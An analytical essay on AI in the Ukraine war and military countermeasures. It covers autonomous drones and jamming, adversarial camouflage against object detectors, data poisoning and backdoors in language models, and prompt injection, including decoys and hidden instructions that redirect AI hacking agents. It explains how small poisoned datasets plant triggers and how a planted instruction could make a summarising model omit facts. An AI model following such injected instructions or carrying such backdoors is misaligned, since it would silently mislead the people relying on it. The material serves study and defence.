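Against the larger Shaheds, Ukraine relies increasingly on interceptors, small drones that chase and destroy other drones. In late 2025 Ukrainian crews used an interceptor called the Sting to shoot down jet-powered Shaheds for the first time, according to a Telegram post by the activist Serhii Sternenko quoted in Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Reportedly Uses Home-Built Sting Drones to Down Shaheds for First Time*. Russia began fitting jammers to its Shaheds to break the interceptors' links, which pushed Ukraine towards autonomy too. By June 2026 Ukraine had shot one down with an interceptor that automated 95% of the attack and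 needed one click from its operator, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026).

Ukraine was shooting down 55% of Russia's jet-powered drones in September 2026, according to *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026). Euronews reported in *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) that the rate had improved by late October, but that disruptions to the Starlink satellite network threatened the gains.

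### How much value jamming has left

The war correspondent Axe (2026) argues in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that terminal guidance has "largely solved" the jamming problem for Ukraine's drone crews. FPV drones received it on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range drones in 2026. Since spring 2026, the longer-range drones have been hitting Russian supply convoys far behind the front.

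Others emphasize how much human control remains. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (2025) wrote that drones with machine learning still generally needed some communication with an operator. A year later, Valle (2026) reported in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that pilots still flew the drones by hand until the last stretch. A jammer that cuts the video feed before lock-on can still prevent the attack, because the pilot never finds the target. Even a Russian security source, whom Rozouvan quotes from the state news agency Tass, said that Ukraine keeps the drones aimed at the most valuable targets under active control.

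On 2 December 2026 Russian drones killed at least nine people in Kyiv. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the Ukrainian president, said afterwards that one "dome" of jamming over the city blocks satellite navigation and another blocks radio control. In his account, reported in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, the Shaheds that still get through rely on their own guidance and strike "practically 'at random'". If he is right, jamming has made it much harder for Russia to hit a chosen power station or headquarters, but does much less to protect the city's residents.

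Better receivers are also making satellite navigation harder to jam, without any help from AI. Russian guided bombs became significantly more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, which Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) attributes to modernised satellite navigation. Swarms may be more vulnerable to jamming, because drones that coordinate an attack have to exchange data, which gives a jammer another link to break. However, Bondar found only small-scale experiments with swarms in early 2025.

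Axe's claim is strongest for the last few hundred metres of a drone's flight, where a portable jammer used to be a vehicle's best protection and now often fails. Jamming remains useful over the rest of the flight, and *Ukraine's war leadership sets new electronic warfare tasks* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Ukraine's leadership was still setting new tasks for electronic warfare in October 2026. Jamming also affects what the enemy buys, since the National Guard would have little reason to fly seven drones in ten on a cable if Russian jammers had stopped working.

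## Camouflage and decoys against AI target recognition

A drone that steers itself past a jammer still has to find its target in its camera image. The software for this is often an object detector, a model that draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each one a label and a confidence score. If a pattern on a truck lowers the score far enough, the software treats the truck as background. Researchers have done this repeatedly in experiments, mostly at short range and with access to a copy of the model. Russia has tried cruder methods in the war in Ukraine, laying tyres on parked bombers and painting white stripes on trucks, but there are no public figures on whether they work.

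### How a detector scores a box

A detector has to locate the objects in an image as well as label them, whereas the classifier that mistook a turtle for a rifle only had to label the image. YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, lays several grids over the image, from coarse to fine, and computes a few candidate boxes for every cell. For an image 256 pixels square, YOLOv3 produces 4,032 candidates. Each candidate consists of the box's position and size, an "objectness" score for whether it contains any object, and a probability for each category, such as car or person.

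Nearly all the candidates cover empty ground, so the software discards every box with a score below a threshold. Where several of the remaining boxes overlap on one object, it keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the best box on a truck has an objectness of 0.9 and a probability of 0.95 for "truck". Its score is the product of the two, about 0.86, so with a threshold of 0.5 the truck appears on the operator's screen. To hide the truck, an attacker has to lower the scores of that box and every other candidate covering the truck to below 0.5, but doesn't have to make the model mistake the truck for something else. The defender can lower the threshold, but then the software will mislabel more bushes and shadows as trucks.

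### Why a designed pattern works

The score depends on thousands of pixels at once. With a copy of the model, an attacker can calculate how much the score would rise or fall if any one pixel became slightly brighter. Take a simplified model in which the score is a weighted sum of 100,000 pixels, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.001, and change the brightness of every pixel by 1% of the full range. If the attacker picks the direction of each change so that it lowers the score, the effects add up:

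100,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 1

That would take a score from certainty to zero. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical total is about √100,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.003. Real detectors are more complicated than a weighted sum but behave roughly like one for small changes.

A 1% change in brightness would not survive printing, sunlight and a camera lens. For physical use, researchers concentrate the change in a visible patch and look for a pattern that works in many conditions:

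P* = arg min<sub>P</sub> E<sub>x,t</sub> [ S(x, P, t) ]

*P* is the pattern, *x* is a picture of a scene, and *t* is a set of conditions such as distance, angle and lighting. *S* is the highest score of any box on the target after a computer inserts the pattern into the scene under those conditions. *E* is the average over many scenes and conditions, and *P*\* is the pattern that minimizes this average. The computer finds it by repeatedly changing the pattern slightly in the direction that lowers the score. Without the averaging, a pattern that worked from one spot might fail when the camera moved.

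Researchers who design adversarial patterns usually add penalties for colours that a printer can't reproduce and for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels (a smoothness penalty). *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) found in simulation that patterns made without the smoothness penalty cut a detector's objectness scores by 33%, while patterns made with a moderate one cut them by about 80%. With a very heavy penalty, the pattern faded to an almost uniform colour and the reduction was 47%.

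Anish Athalye and colleagues used this kind of averaging for their 3D-printed turtle, which lawyers now cite in debates about deceived weapons. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues made a model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign by putting stickers on it. A year later, Simen Thys and colleagues used a printed sheet of paper to hide a person from a detector, which was harder because the detector had thousands of candidate boxes in which to find the person. Zhu, Huang and colleagues trace this history and add their own recent experiment in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026).

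### Cars seen from above

The experiment closest to a drone's view of a target used printed patches on and around ordinary cars. Woo and Lee compared a patch on the roof, about 1.2 metres by 0.8, with long strips on the ground around the car. In simulation the strips worked better, lowering objectness (the detector's score for whether an object is present) by 86%, compared with 73% for the roof patch. On a street filmed from about 40 metres up, the roof patch worked better, lowering the score by 66% to 80%, while the strips lowered it by 57% in one setting and 25% in another. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips fail when they are slightly out of place, whereas a roof patch moves with the car.

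In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) concluded that the threat from such attacks was realistic but depended on lighting, weather, season and distance. A later table of outdoor results cites their experiment, so the table's measurements may be several years old.

A lower detection score does not always hide the car. If the normal score is 0.9, reducing it to 34% of that value gives about 0.31. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would then miss the car, but one with a threshold of 0.3 would still detect it.

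In the simulation, the detector's average precision, a standard measure of accuracy, was only 56% on cars without patches. A random control pattern on the roof lowered it to 20%, and the designed pattern lowered it to 6%. The random pattern therefore accounts for 36 of the 50 points lost, although Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the design. Their objectness measure supports them better, since the designed roof patch reduced it by 73% and the random one by 29%. Still, covering much of a car's roof with almost anything seems to impair a detector that was not very accurate to begin with.

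A patch covers one surface, so other teams have designed camouflage for the whole vehicle, which they usually test on scale models. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes patterns printed on 1:24 models of an Audi. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) uses a projector for its physical test.

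*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest results, from tests on a 1:18 model car covered in printed film. The researchers designed the pattern to fool four detectors at once, choosing detectors that responded to different features of the car. They counted the car as hidden when a detector's score fell below 50%. The pattern hid it from those four detectors in 66% of cases, about ten percentage points less than in their simulator. They attributed the gap to differences between the simulated and real scenes.

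### Hiding from a thermal camera

A thermal camera records the heat that objects give off, so ordinary printed colours have little effect on it. Zhu and colleagues made their pattern from squares of aerogel, a very light insulating material, fixed inside clothing. The squares could not be seen from outside but appeared cold and dark on the thermal image. Eight volunteers turned on the spot three, five or seven metres from the camera, wearing clothes with the designed pattern, clothes with randomly placed squares, or ordinary clothes.

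Clothes with squares in a designed arrangement hid people from a YOLOv9 detector in 80% of images indoors and 77% outdoors. With randomly arranged squares, the rates were 27% and 23%, so the arrangement matters. The detector missed people in ordinary clothes 7% to 8% of the time. The designed clothes' success rate fell by about 20 percentage points when people crossed their arms and dropped quickly beyond eight metres. The effect also weakened in hot weather, when the squares were nearly as warm as the wearer.

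In *AdvDyn*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested thermal patches that change with the background. Most of the team works at China's National University of Defense Technology, and the paper presents the work as a way to protect military assets. The patches, made of foil and insulating tape, hid people in 94% of images indoors, 82% in front of vegetation and 53% in front of buildings. A version designed for vegetation reached 91% there but only 31% in town, so a soldier who walked from a wood into a village would lose most of the protection.

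Chen and colleagues' solution was a panel of 24 cells that give off more or less heat depending on the voltage. With the right pattern for each background, the panel succeeded in 82% of images in the field and 56% in town. Their abstract gives a figure of up to 91.55% for switching patches, but the tables contain no such result.

### Patterns against models the attacker has never seen

Without a copy of the enemy's model, an army has to design its camouflage pattern against other models and hope that it also works on the enemy's. Most recent experiments test this on detectors that were not used to design the pattern.

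| Experiment | Target | Success on the detector used in the design | Success on other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, one model | People, thermal | 77–80% | 19% (DINO), 50% (YOLOv8) |
| Zhu and colleagues, three models | People, thermal | not given | 57% (DINO), 68% (YOLOv8) |
| Chen and colleagues, simulated | People, thermal | 81% | 24% (YOLOv8) to 86% (RetinaNet) |
| Liu and colleagues, four models | Model car, ordinary camera | 66% | 71–73% |

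The rows are not directly comparable because each team chose its own threshold, from 0.3 for Chen and colleagues in their physical tests to 0.7 for Zhu and colleagues, and a higher threshold makes hiding easier. Still, designing a pattern against several models helps a lot. Zhu and colleagues tripled their success against DINO this way, probably because a pattern tuned to one model exploits quirks of that model, while one that has to work on several must interfere with features they share. The camouflage by Liu and colleagues even did slightly better on unseen detectors than on the four it was designed against, perhaps because those four were harder to fool.

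The "unseen" detectors in these tests are only public research models, and some are close relatives of the ones used in the design. A military detector that engineers have trained on their own combat footage could differ much more from the design models. It could also be a retrained version of the same open software, which would give an attacker a good head start.

Distance is a more immediate problem. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers eight metres in 0.4 seconds, so clothing that works only within eight metres would take effect after the drone had chosen its target. The range depends on how many pixels the pattern fills in the camera image. Larger patterns, such as the roof patches, therefore work from further away, and a truck has room for a larger pattern than a jacket does.

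The success rates also measure performance on single images, but a truck has to stay hidden for as long as a drone is searching, and the drone's software may examine 30 frames a second. If a pattern hides the truck in 80% of frames, and each frame is an independent chance, the detector has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>) of finding the truck at least once in ten frames. Consecutive frames look much alike, so the true figure would be lower.

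### Tyres on Russian bombers

By late August 2023 Russia had begun laying car tyres on the wings and fuselages of bombers at Engels, an air base about 300 miles from Ukraine. Tyres later appeared on other aircraft, including Su-34 strike jets. Some observers thought they were makeshift armour against drones. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* argues that they were meant to confuse missiles that compare the view ahead with stored images, by breaking up the aircraft's outline.

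The only official account in that article comes from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of U.S. Central Command. She said in September 2024 that with tyres on a plane's wings "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone treats this as confirmation of its theory, but Moore's quoted words do not mention Russia, and she was using the tyres as an example in a discussion of how quickly soldiers can retrain a model. Russia has not said whether the tyres work, according to SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* The tyres are most likely meant to confuse enemy sensors, but this is still an interpretation by outside observers.

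It is also unclear whether the tyres are a countermeasure against AI in the strict sense. Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow cruise missiles, which use infrared images to find their targets in the last part of the flight, and had reportedly adapted its own Neptune missile to do something similar. Software can compare an image with a stored one without a trained model, whereas Moore was talking about models that learn from examples. Tyres might interfere with both because they change the aircraft's shape and possibly its heat pattern. At about the time Storm Shadow arrived, Russia painted large parts of its Black Sea warships with dark, infrared-suppressing paint, very likely for the same reason, according to The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack*.

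### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, pictures appeared of Russian army trucks with white stripes or leaf-like swirls painted over their dark green bodies and their wheels. A Russian military blogger said the aim was to confuse Ukraine's Hornet drones. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, explained in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer resemble the pictures the drones' AI model was trained on.

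If the Russians chose the zebra stripes on their trucks by eye, as seems likely, the stripes are a weaker method than an adversarial patch. They resemble the random patterns in the experiments more than the designed ones, and random squares hid people from a thermal detector only about a quarter of the time. But the stripes cover the whole truck, and Woo and Lee's random roof patch considerably reduced a detector's accuracy. Another Russian blogger, quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), thought the stripes were unlikely to affect modern algorithms at all.

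The white stripes make a truck conspicuous to people. Newdick (2026) points out in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* that human operators still oversee many AI-assisted drones, and that engineers could train a drone to look for the stripes, which nothing else on the battlefield has. Branka Marijan, a Canadian researcher, warned in the Modern Ghana article that a model trained too heavily on such a pattern might also flag a logo on a civilian vehicle.

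Humphreys expects any particular paint job to have a "brief shelf life", because the Ukrainians can retrain their models on thousands of pictures of striped trucks. The Russians can then repaint. Moore had argued that retraining gains very little if it takes six months and the enemy swaps the tyres for something else the next day. She wanted soldiers in the field to be able to label new pictures and have a model retrained on them quickly.

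Retraining may be less effective against a carefully designed pattern. When Zhu and colleagues added images of their own pattern to a detector's training data, one for every nine ordinary images, the pattern's success rate in simulation fell only from 86% to 75%. They report that a larger share of altered images would have reduced the detector's accuracy on ordinary images by more than ten points. Stripes are probably easier for a detector to learn because they are large, vivid and similar from truck to truck.

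### Decoys

Decoys, unlike hiding patterns, are meant to raise the target-recognition score of something worthless so that the enemy uses a weapon on it. Russia has painted outlines of Tu-95 bombers on the tarmac at Engels and the outline of a submarine at a naval base, with a fake conning tower to add height. Ukraine has used physical decoys more than Russia has, according to The War Zone, and China has tried decoy guns in an exercise.

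A decoy's designer doesn't need a copy of the enemy's model. If a decoy looks enough like a bomber to convince a person, it has a fair chance of convincing software trained on pictures of bombers, and it still works if an analyst checks the result. An adversarial patch lacks this advantage, because an operator who looks at the video will see a truck with an odd panel on its roof.

But good decoys are expensive. General David Allvin, then head of the U.S. Air Force, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer be enough, because advanced algorithms would discount it immediately. He thought a decoy now had to imitate an aircraft's emissions and the daily activity around it. Decoys protect aircraft much less when software can identify most of them. If an airfield has ten bombers and ten decoys, an attacker who can't tell them apart and picks targets at random wastes about half the missiles.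 If software rules out eight of the decoys, the attacker wastes about two in twelve, or 17%.

### Adding a second sensor

The defender's most obvious reply to a painted pattern is a sensor that does not depend on paint. Marijan expects the stripes to offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on thermal imaging. Suppose a pattern cuts a camera's detection rate to 20% while a thermal sensor still detects 90% of the trucks, and the two err independently. Both miss a truck with a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so at least one of them detects it

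1 − 0.08 = 92%

of the time. Independence makes little difference here. Even if the camera found only trucks that the thermal sensor had also found, the combined rate would be 90%.

The calculation depends far more on the thermal sensor keeping its 90% detection rate. If insulation cut that to 20% as well, roughly the level in the Tsinghua clothing tests by Zhu and colleagues, the combined rate would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%. Researchers have made single patches that work against both ordinary and thermal cameras, but these seem to be less effective as a result. When Chen and colleagues tried one against a thermal detector, it succeeded in only 21% of cases, although they were testing a rival to their own design. Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, points out in the Modern Ghana article that Russia could also combine striped paint with ordinary thermal camouflage.

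A second sensor adds its own false alarms. If each sensor wrongly reports a truck in 5% of empty scenes, a drone that accepts either report will be wrong in almost 10% of them, again assuming independent errors. A force that worries about hitting civilians might therefore require both sensors to agree before the drone attacks. In the original example, that lowers the detection rate to 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%, below the 20% that the deceived camera achieves alone. The force could instead let the drone search with either sensor and have an operator check each detection, but the operator would need a communications link, which the enemy can jam.

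## False data and hidden instructions against language models

Armed forces use language models to sort intelligence reports, summarise foreign news and draft assessments for command staffs. An opponent can corrupt the data that such a model learns from (data poisoning) or place instructions in the text it processes once in use (prompt injection). The public evidence on both comes from research models, commercial chatbots and AI hacking tools.

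Chinese sources describe the country's military language models in unusual detail. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a report for the security company Recorded Future, reviews Chinese military articles, patents and procurement records. Researchers from the Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities adapted Llama 13B, a model from the American company Meta, to produce intelligence from public material, known as open-source intelligence. Another team at the academy applied for a patent on a model that writes Chinese news briefs from English-language websites. In May 2025, a research institute of Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, received a patent for a model that would learn from public sources, human agents, intercepted signals, maps and satellite images, and technical data on weapons.

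Haver says it is unclear how far the Chinese military will adopt these tools, and cautions that their developers have reason to exaggerate. In 2023 a Chinese team at the academy warned that rivals could use generative AI to produce fake technical documents and mislead China's defence intelligence.

### Three points of entry

Text would enter the Norinco model at three stages. The first is pretraining, the initial training on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Norinco's institute would leave this stage to others and start from ChatGLM, an open model by the company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. The second is fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples of the task. Military specialists would filter, check and supplement some of these examples. The third is when the model is in use, and the system would draw on a store of recent intelligence, updated in real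 time, to help compose the model's inputs.

Unlike poisoned training data, a false report in the document store does not change the model's weights. It does harm only when the system retrieves it, so the owner can fix the problem by deleting the report.

### A backdoor from 250 documents

Earlier research on poisoned pretraining assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. A model with 13 billion weights might train on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and 0.1% of that would be about 155,000 documents of the average length in the experiment below. Under this assumption, the attack would become less practical as models grew and trained on more data.

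*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of training data that is poisoned hardly affects whether an attack works. The team, from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to create a backdoor, a trigger phrase that would make the model produce gibberish.

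With 100 documents the backdoor failed. With 250 it worked in models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so the poisoned share for the largest model was

250 × 1,680 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The team measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text, and the rise in the poisoned models exceeded 200.

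Larger models learn from fewer examples, and Souly and colleagues suggest that this offsets the dilution. Ordinary text also almost never contains the trigger, which probably helps the attacker, because training on another billion clean documents does little to undo a link that none of them contradicts.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The team taught a Llama model with 8 billion weights to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the backdoor.

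An operator would notice gibberish at once, though. A model that quietly left one brigade out of its summaries would be far more useful to an enemy, but nobody knows whether such a behaviour would need more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

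*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, overstates these results when it cites the study as evidence that 250 documents can compromise the answers of very large models. It also calls a full retrain the only fix, but the effect of clean training suggests that less extensive repairs may be possible.

### Poison that passes inspection

A model's owner can screen the training data, but a stress test published in October 2026 makes screening look less dependable. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic told the company's model Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misbehave. Claude succeeded when given enough attempts, mostly by writing fiction and role-play.

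A month later, *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed that clean data can activate poisoned data that has no effect by itself. The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary number lists, written for other users, to the training data. The resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

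They explain this with a simple regression:

trait = *a* × task + *b* × trigger

Here the trait is answering in German, the task is continuing a list of numbers, and the trigger is the name. Task and trigger equal 1 when present and 0 when absent, and their weights are *a* and *b*. Every poisoned example contains both, so training on those alone establishes only that *a* + *b* = 1 and tends to attribute the trait to the task. The clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the trait, which forces *a* to 0 and therefore *b* to 1. A question about the weather doesn't involve the task, so only *b* matters, and adding the name is enough to make the model answer in German.

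Number lists carry a hidden trait only between models with the same starting weights. An attacker could meet this condition if a military developer built on a public model such as Llama or ChatGLM, which anyone can download. Clean data also activated backdoors in experiments without a shared starting model. In one, Clarke and colleagues trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits, some with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7". Adding clean digits raised the share of other patched digits that the classifier read as 7 from 9.8% to 60.5%. A backdoor in target-recognition software might work similarly, with a mark on a vehicle in place of the patch.

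An inspector who trains a test model on a suspicious batch of data may therefore find nothing wrong with it. But an attacker who can't see the rest of the enemy's data can't predict how strong the backdoor will be. In a training set of 30,000 examples, the German backdoor was strongest, at 58.7%, when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and it disappeared when all of them were. The clean examples also had to resemble the poisoned ones closely. Unrelated training data weakened the effect, which fits what Souly and colleagues saw when they continued training on general text.

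### Did Russia poison the chatbots?

The best-known suspected attempt to poison language models on a large scale is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish content from Russian state media and friendly influencers in dozens of languages. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, but few people seem to read its websites. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, concluded that the intended audience was chatbots.

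NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, then tested ten chatbots and reported that they repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Axios covered the result in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes both the figure and the explanation. NewsGuard had not published its full list of questions, and it had counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. In the paper's own test, in April 2025, researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions several times each, from Britain and Switzerland. Of 416 answers, 21 supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers cited a Pravda site, nearly all in reply to narrow questions about details that reputable outlets had not covered. The researchers call such gaps data voids and argue that the chatbots cited Pravda because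 web searches turned up little else.

Thirteen questions are too few to support a firm conclusion. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) automated the process and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models to 6,000 questions. Fewer than 10% of the answers to questions drawn from Kremlin propaganda agreed with it, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

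Three other studies produced higher numbers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, whose results The Insider reported, counted citations of Russian state-linked sources. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index chose topics that mainstream media had barely covered. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited centre in Riga, examined 18,263 answers about Latvia's election.

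| Study | Questions | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | False claims from Pravda | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | Kremlin claims, some very obscure | Supporting the claim | 5% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | The same | Citing a Pravda site | 8% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Drawn from Kremlin propaganda | Agreeing with it | under 10% |
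| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | Neutral to manipulative | Citing Russian state-linked sources | 18% |
| GDI | Topics in data voids | Repeating contested or false claims | 70–71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Latvian election, in Russian | Citing hostile-state sources | 34.6% |

The studies disagree in large part because they counted different things. A chatbot that cites a Russian ministry for the ministry's own position has not repeated a falsehood, and the answers about Latvia were generally factual. GDI's 70% fits the data-void explanation well, since its questions concerned topics that few sources besides Kremlin-aligned sites cover.

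The Latvian results fit the data-void explanation less well, because hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. Such sources were cited in 34.6% of answers in Russian, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. But Pravda sites made up only 1% of these citations. Most were of openly Russian state media and institutions, which a search in Russian would be expected to find. Data voids are probably a good explanation for repeated falsehoods but a poor one for citations in general. Neither set of results is strong evidence that the Pravda network has changed how chatbots answer.

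### Web search and training data

These studies mainly detected material that the chatbots found by searching the web, and a chatbot's developer can quickly block a website. Text that a model has absorbed in training is harder to remove. According to DFRLab, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training, held 37 of the Pravda network's English-language pages in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

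Presence in the archive doesn't prove that any model learned from the pages. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, the first sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed the text almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The same test did not reproduce text from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. The test was inconclusive for Pravda because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the articles existed. Glassbridge, a Chinese network, accidentally kept its text out of the archive because its pages load the text with a script that the archive's crawler does not run.

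It is misleading to compare the 40,000 Pravda pages with the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed, because those documents taught the model what to do after a phrase that appeared nowhere else in its training data. The Pravda articles are about a war that millions of other documents describe differently, and a model trained on all of this material also learns from those other accounts.

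A government can shift a language model's answers by controlling enough of the text available for training. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in a large open training set matched text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. When they gave a model with 13 billion weights extra training on 6,400 such documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no effect. Across 37 countries, they also found that models' answers were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

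This influence is strongest at home, in a language whose press the government controls. A foreign military lacks that control over what its opponent's population writes. Chuck de Caro has proposed flooding enemy models with ambiguous names. That material would have to compete with everything else on the web about the same people, so it would work best for names about which little has been written.

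### Why a model takes data for instructions

Prompt injection requires no access to training. A language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and any document it has to process as one long sequence of tokens, and computes a probability for each possible next token:

P(next token | all the tokens so far)

A conventional database program can keep the command "delete" separate from a customer record that contains the word "delete", but a language model has no separate place for commands. Whether it treats a sentence as an instruction or as material to summarise depends on associations it learned in training. Developers mark where a document begins and ends, and train the model to ignore instructions inside it. This makes the model less likely to follow a planted instruction but can't rule it out.

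Suppose a model writes news briefs from foreign websites, like the one in the Chinese patent application, and one of the pages contains an instruction for any AI system to leave out a certain port. A human analyst would find the instruction odd and ignore it, but the model might follow it. The officer who receives the brief could then notice the omission only by opening the original page.

### Misleading AI hackers

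Much of the work on using this weakness against attackers concerns hacking agents, which are language models that operate software tools. The agent probes a computer network, reads the response and decides what to try next. Since the responses come from the defender's machines, the defender controls much of what the agent reads. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) points out that misleading text can therefore redirect an agent without changing the underlying model.

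*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) describes Mantis, an early defence of this kind. Mantis lured an attacker's AI agent to a decoy that looked vulnerable, then sent it hidden instructions that could make it disrupt its own work or give the defender access to the attacker's computer. Its developers acknowledged that success depended largely on whether the attacker could modify the model to resist such instructions.

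Later defences rely more on false evidence than on hidden orders. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to study a web application in advance and plant fake pages and passwords around it. Anyone who opens one of these pages or tries one of the passwords is almost certainly an intruder, so ordinary software sends all their further requests to an isolated copy of the application, where even a successful break-in does no harm.

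The researchers tested this on Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an open-source hacking framework that criminals and spies had adopted within weeks of its release in July 2026.

| Attacker and tasks | Real break-ins without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, tasks used to design the defence | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| ARTEX, the same tasks | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 (31 valid runs) |
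| ARTEX, new tasks | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Across the two sets of tasks, 30 of the tasks that ARTEX had won without the defence had valid runs with it, and ARTEX broke in on none of them. That result is still compatible with a true break-in rate of up to about 12%. ARTEX's attack worked in about half of the runs, but against the copy, so the defence did not make ARTEX worse at hacking. On 30 of 120 tasks, ARTEX reported a planted secret to its operator as genuine, and in five of those cases it had identified a different item as a decoy.

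Redirecting attackers seems to matter more than deceiving them. Roh and colleagues note that AgentTrap, which puts decoys beside a real weakness but leaves the weakness within reach, lowered the success rate of attacks only from 95.8% to 79.2%, though on different tasks from those used to test their own system. Their system also has gaps. It would treat an attacker who returned under a new identity as a new visitor, and anything harmful that arrives before the first mistake reaches the real application.

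Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, tested whether warning an AI agent about honeypots, or decoy machines, helps it recognise them. They ran three models against networks that included honeypots. Without a warning, the agents identified 19% of the honeypots. With a description of the telltale signs, they identified 97%, and mistook a real service for a decoy only 0.7% of the time. The agents saw nearly the same evidence in both cases, and only the prompt differed. The researchers also showed that an intruder who recognises a honeypot can sometimes disable it or falsify what it records.

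Their honeypots were well-known open-source products whose telltale signs other researchers had already published. Decoys that a model designs afresh for each application should be harder to describe in advance. The attackers in the Gingerbread House experiments had a general warning to distrust convenient shortcuts, but they still fell for the decoys. Even so, an attacker can add a warning by writing one paragraph, while the defender has to rebuild the decoys, so 97% is a bad sign for any defence that stays the same for long.

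### A closed military model

A military model on a classified network is harder to attack than a public chatbot. Outsiders can't query it, so an attacker can't check whether a backdoor works or adjust the wording of an injection until it succeeds. Its owners also choose the fine-tuning data, so an enemy would need a spy, a break-in or a corrupted supplier to tamper with it, and that kind of access would often have more valuable uses than planting bad examples.

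Text from the public web still reaches these systems through the base model. The Chinese projects start from Llama, ChatGLM and similar models, so they inherit what those models learned in pretraining. Careful fine-tuning may or may not remove a backdoor, and Souly and colleagues describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. An attacker would also have to plant the poison well before the model's training, guess which base model the enemy would choose, and later get the trigger into the model's input. The same poisoned pages could also end up in the training data of the attacker's own side, much as the British feared that Window would be used against them.

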